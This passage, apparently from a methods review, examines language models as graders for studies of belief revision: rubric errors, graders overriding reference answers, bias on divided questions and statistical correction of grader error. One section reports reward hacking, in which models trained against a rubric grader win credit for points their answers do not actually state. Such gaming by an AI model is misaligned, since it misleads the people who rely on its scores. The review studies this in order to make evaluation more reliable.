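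A person or a model therefore has to read the explanation, usually without a reference to compare it with. AceMath-7B-RM graded without a reference, and at its low threshold it accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, even in mathematics.

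## Language models as graders of free text and contested positions

A rule can score a probability written inside a tag, but chatbots mostly answer in prose. After reading two conflicting studies, a model might write, "I'm a little less sure than I was, though I'd still lean towards yes." This answer takes back part of an earlier claim but contains no number that a rule could score.

Language models can usually interpret free-text answers. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a human annotator and a model-based grader labelled the same answers, 50 from each tested model for each of three types of question. They agreed on 98.0% of answers to questions with one correct answer, 99.3% where there were several, and 100% for ambiguous questions, where the label depended mainly on whether the reply gave a concrete answer.

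Human grading is also slow. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) needed about 500 person-hours to label 2,458 items, or about 12 minutes per item, including a second label and settling disagreements. Using a model as the grader saves this time but not the time spent deciding what to look for. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 31,607 grading criteria for CL-bench, a test of learning from supplied documents. Preparing each of its 500 sets of documents, along with the tasks and criteria, took about 20 hours, for a total of about 10,000 hours.

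### When the grader disagrees with the reference

A language model used as a grader may rely on facts from its training instead of the answer key. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones, such as one goalkeeper's name with another's. They had 13 models grade two answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. They instructed the models to grade against the reference supplied, so the answer matching the replacement should pass and the other should fail.

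The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on science questions, with replacements drawn at random from other questions.

| Grader | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

Half of the answers match the reference, so a grader that rejected every answer would score 50%. Llama-3.3-70B scored below 50%, so it must also have accepted more than a quarter of the answers that contradicted the reference.

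The graders' own knowledge seems to cause the drop in accuracy. A grader's accuracy hardly changed when Lee and colleagues used its own wrong answer to a question as the reference. Accuracy fell less on facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop in accuracy on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

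The best reply to this objection is that GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that stronger models may make worse graders, because GPT-5.2 was easily disrupted when a text contradicted what it had learned. But that result came from question answering, and the paper's small check of grading used GPT-4o, so the direct measurement of GPT-5 as a grader is better evidence.

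Older graders remain a problem for tests of belief revision, which often use invented or altered evidence. The correct answer in such a test may be false in the real world. A grader that overrides the answer key will sometimes catch a real mistake in it, but the researcher then no longer knows what standard the scores reflect.

### Marking against a list of criteria

Researchers often try to restrain a grader by giving it a rubric, a list of criteria to check one by one. A formula then combines the verdicts. In the usual version, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes it, each criterion has a weight, and

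score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all desirable criteria

Undesirable features have negative weights, and the formula keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose a rubric for the two-study example gives 4 points for leaving the probability at 0.8 and 2 points each for mentioning both studies, comparing their strength and explaining the conclusion. A model that wrongly drops to 0.5 but meets the other three criteria scores 6 out of 10. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this as a weakness of adding up points, since meeting easy criteria can compensate for failing a critical one. A researcher can instead group criteria so that a reply earns no points for a group unless it meets every criterion in it.

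Peng and colleagues tested how accurately 18 models apply rubrics. Each item pairs one criterion with either a research report or the record of a coding session, and the model decides whether the text meets the criterion. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on criteria that the text met and its accuracy on criteria that the text did not meet.

| | Research reports | Coding sessions |
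|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Average overlap between the three models' errors | 16.1% | 20.6% |

The best model in each column did about as well as the human annotators. The comparison slightly favors the humans, because they produced the final labels by settling the disagreements among their own labels.

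Peng and colleagues found two main types of failure. In partial satisfaction, the grader treats partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion. In their example, an assistant refuses to reveal a secret key but quotes a confidential instruction in its refusal. The criterion is whether the assistant avoided quoting the instruction, but the grader passes the response because it protected the key. In requirement expansion, the grader fails a text for lacking something the criterion doesn't require, such as particular wording.

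Partial satisfaction and requirement expansion could both distort a count of revised beliefs. A grader that accepts partial satisfaction would count "I'm a little less sure" as a full retraction. A grader that adds requirements would miss a change of mind because the model didn't explain it.

When grading coding sessions, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were lenient, while Claude was strict about facts and formatting. A grader that is strict on one task may therefore be lenient on another.

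A lenient grader and a strict one can have the same balanced accuracy but give different revision rates. Suppose 40% of models' replies actually revise a belief. A lenient grader that recognises 98% of revisions and 80% of non-revisions will give a revision rate of 51%. A strict grader that recognises 80% of revisions and 98% of non-revisions will give 33%, although both have a balanced accuracy of 89%.

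A grader's score also depends on the wording of its prompt. On a fifth of the items, Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that required each criterion to be met explicitly and completely. For coding sessions, this prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. For research reports, it changed the six tested models' scores by between −4.0 and +1.0 points. Giving a grader four or five criteria at once lowered every model's score on coding sessions, often by more than ten points. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites a study in which graders' verdicts agreed poorly across languages (a kappa of about 0.3).

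A practical remedy for these problems is to choose the prompt using a sample that people have labelled, then keep it fixed. However, the good scores apply only to clear criteria. Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, along with any that called for subjective preference. They would probably also have removed a criterion such as "Gives the second study enough weight".

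### Credit for things the reply does not say

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which a grader judged that a medical or scientific answer met a criterion but three leading models all disagreed. The table gives the share of each type of error, with invented examples about belief revision.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | Reply that a grader wrongly credits |
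|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Mentions both studies and says that they cancel | Mentions both studies |
| Treating an implicit claim as explicit | 34.6% | States that its view has not changed | Describes the conflict and stops |
| Matching imprecisely | 29.4% | Says that the instrument was faulty | Says that measurement is difficult in this field |

The second type is an especially difficult problem for testing belief revision, because people and models often leave the reader to infer their final position. If a grader infers that position, it is reporting its own inference as the model's stated belief.

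GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the task of checking criteria rather than from one model's weaknesses. Their evidence is limited, however, because no person decided which credits were wrong, and GPT-5.4, one of the three models on the panel, also wrote the descriptions from which the types were derived. The sample contains only false acceptances, so it cannot show how often graders add requirements. The answers also came from models being trained against the grader, which may make them unusual.

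A strong grader cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. After a model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, judges given the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers. The trained model's answers covered more of the required points but were less accurate and less concise.

### Shared errors, related models and new versions

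If a tested model overlooks the reason to distrust a study, a grader that overlooks the same reason will mark its reply correct. Adding graders doesn't help if they all overlook it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) makes this point about averaging several graders' scores.

The errors of the three leading graders tested by Peng and colleagues overlap well above chance, although the paper calls the overlap surprisingly low and concludes that the graders are not interchangeable. If overlap means the errors two graders share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, and both make equally many, then an overlap of 16.1% means that the second grader is wrong on 28% of the items the first gets wrong. The figure would be about 7% if graders with these scores made errors independently. For coding sessions, the figures are 34% and about 13%. A second grader from another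 developer will therefore catch most of the first one's errors, but fewer than it would if their errors were independent. Asking the same grader repeatedly and taking a majority vote helped for the first three to five votes, after which only its consistent errors remained.

Researchers also worry that models favour their own writing or that of related models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) allows a rough check. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4, marked exam answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. If Gemma 4 favoured its predecessor, it should have scored Gemma 3 higher, relative to Qwen 2.5, than Mistral Large did. It did, but only by 1.2 percentage points in biology and 0.8 in mathematics, well within the margin of error. Both graders ranked Gemma 3 below Qwen 2.5, although Gemma 3 was slightly more accurate. So in this case, whether the grader was related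 to the model mattered much less than the errors both graders made. Style may matter more in essays than in exam answers.

Finally, developers replace their models, and a new version may grade differently. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 short factual answers. This is reassuring, since models from two developers should differ more than two versions of the same model. But most of the disagreements involved the labels "partially" and "other", which the paper leaves out of its analysis. A study of belief revision could not leave them out, because partial retractions are often what it is meant to count.

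Graders that agree on ordinary items can still differ widely on others. GPT-4o and GPT-5 graded science answers within a point of each other with the original references, but 45 points apart with the wrong references. A researcher who keeps the original replies can at least regrade them all when the grader changes.

### Taking sides on divided questions

All these tests have a reference or a definite criterion. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions on which people disagree or the answer is unknown, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. Five models first answered the questions themselves, with a neutral reply among the options. Each model then judged two answers written by another copy of itself, one for each side and each up to 100 words long. In one format the judge picked the better answer or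 declared a tie. In the other it gave each answer a mark out of ten, and equal marks counted as neutral.

The table shows how much the share of neutral verdicts changed, in percentage points, when two of the models went from answering to judging.

| Type of question | Claude 3.5 Haiku, choosing | GPT-4o, choosing | Claude 3.5 Haiku, marking | GPT-4o, marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal taste | −79 | −75 | −51 | −78 |
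| Unsolved questions | −92 | −78 | −56 | −62 |
| Public controversies | −84 | −79 | −46 | −61 |
| Moral dilemmas | −45 | −54 | +13 | −42 |
| Who or what caused an event | −10 | −20 | +50 | +20 |
| Social norms | −52 | −71 | +27 | −38 |
| Ambiguous stories | −14 | −24 | +62 | +16 |

All five models were less neutral on every type of question when choosing between two answers than when writing open answers. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the neutrality of the open answers may be superficial.

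That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The prompt asked the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, so a judge with no opinion about friendship could still prefer the better-written answer. When the researchers reduced the answers to a bare "yes" and "no", GPT-4o gave both very low marks and became extremely neutral, which suggests that its earlier choices depended on the arguments. But the judges did tend to favour "no" on scientific questions with mixed results, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections.

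None of these judges had to mark a balanced answer, so the study does not directly show that graders penalise ambivalence. It does give researchers reason to be careful about asking a grader whether a reply to mixed evidence reached the right conclusion. A grader that leans towards "no" on cranberry juice may approve a fall from 0.7 to 0.5 as a sensible revision but criticise an equally large rise from 0.3 to 0.5. Researchers can check for this by swapping "yes" and "no" throughout the evidence and the reply, then grading both versions. The two verdicts should match, except where background knowledge gives a real reason for them to differ.

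The choice of labels also affects the grades. In early trials, GPT-4o usually took a side unless the prompt listed a neutral option, so a grader should be able to choose "undecided" and "no change" as well as "for" and "against". The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may lean less. The perfect agreement on ambiguous questions in *Why Don't You Know?* is encouraging, but that grader only had to judge whether a reply committed to an answer, not whether it should have.

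### One answer graded three ways

Suppose a model first writes, "Caffeine probably helps long-term memory. I'd say 80%." After reading two equally strong studies with opposite results, it writes, "I no longer think the first study settles the matter. But the second is no stronger, and together they leave me where I started." The correct posterior is still 0.8, and the model has kept that estimate.

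| Method | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Revised, so wrong | The reply contains "I no longer think" |
| Open-ended verdict from a model | Could be either | The grader may compare the reply with the evidence, with a belief that conflicting studies require 50%, or with its own view of caffeine |
| A model extracts the positions and a rule scores them | 0.8 before, 0.8 after, so correct | The words "80%" and "where I started" support the two positions |

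A programmer could add an exception for "where I started", but the next model might write "back to square one", which the exception would miss. The open-ended verdict avoids that problem, but it requires the grader to interpret the reply and judge it in the same step.

In the third method, the grader is given the two replies but neither the studies nor the answer key, so it has less opportunity to judge the conclusion. It returns each position as a number, with the words that support it. A rule then subtracts one number from the other and compares the difference with the key. If a contested question has no key, the output is only that the change was zero, because the replies can't establish more than that. A person can check the extracted positions without knowing who is right, as with GroupQA's stance labels.

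Extraction can still go wrong. If the second reply had said only that the studies conflict, the grader might fill in 0.5 or 0.8, so it needs the option "not stated". Many replies support only a direction of change, such as "less confident than before", and assigning them a number would add false precision. The prompt must also ask for the writer's position, unlike the Martingale Score's prompt, which asked GPT-4o for its own position. Judging the reasoning still requires a rubric or a human reader.

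### Correcting a count

A researcher who knows how often a grader errs can correct its totals without finding the individual errors. Suppose 400 of 1,000 model replies are real revisions, and the grader recognises 90% of revisions (its sensitivity) and 80% of non-revisions (its specificity). It counts 360 of the 400 revisions and wrongly adds 120 of the other 600 replies, so it reports 480 revisions, or 48% instead of 40%.

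Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it gives (0.48 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40.

With these error rates, the uncorrected figure is too high when the true rate is below two thirds and too low when it is above. The errors also shrink differences between models. If two models' true revision rates are 40% and 60%, the uncorrected figures are 48% and 62%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to 14 points.

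To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people label a sample of replies that the grader has also labelled. This sample adds its own uncertainty. If it contains 100 revisions and 100 non-revisions, the 95% interval around the corrected 40% would run from roughly 31% to 49%. The correction removes the bias, but a small study may still be unable to distinguish 40% from 48%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs labelled by people, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. None of those 164 pairs consisted of two human comments, so the study had to assume that the same error rates applied to such pairs. The paper describes this assumption as plausible but untested.

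### When the correction makes a comparison worse

The same assumption is riskier when a researcher compares two models. Suppose both revise 40% of the time, but the second hedges more, so the grader recognises only 60% of its non-revisions. The grader reports revision rates of 48% for the first model and 60% for the second. If the researcher corrects both with the first model's error rates, the estimates become 40% and 57%, which widens the false gap from 12 percentage points to 17.

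The formula widens the gap because it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.70 here. The closer this divisor is to zero, the more the division magnifies any mismatch in error rates. The divisor is also the "advantage" of a correct answer in training.

Fiedler found this with real answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The table shows the difference estimated with each grader, in percentage points. A negative figure means the estimate wrongly put Qwen 2.5 ahead.

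| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Human labels for each model, adjusted by the grader's verdicts | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the wrong answer more extreme, and its 95% intervals excluded zero. With separate error rates, the intervals included zero but were too wide to be useful, running from about −64 to +53 points with Mistral Large. The last method starts from the accuracy people measured on a sample of each model's answers and refines it with the grader's verdicts on the rest. It got the direction right but overstated the difference.

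No formula could do much better with these graders. On Gemma 3's biology answers, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4, so their verdicts barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The figures were 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's answers, so a researcher who had labelled only those would have had no warning of the problem. A study that compares how often models revise their beliefs therefore needs human-checked replies from every model.
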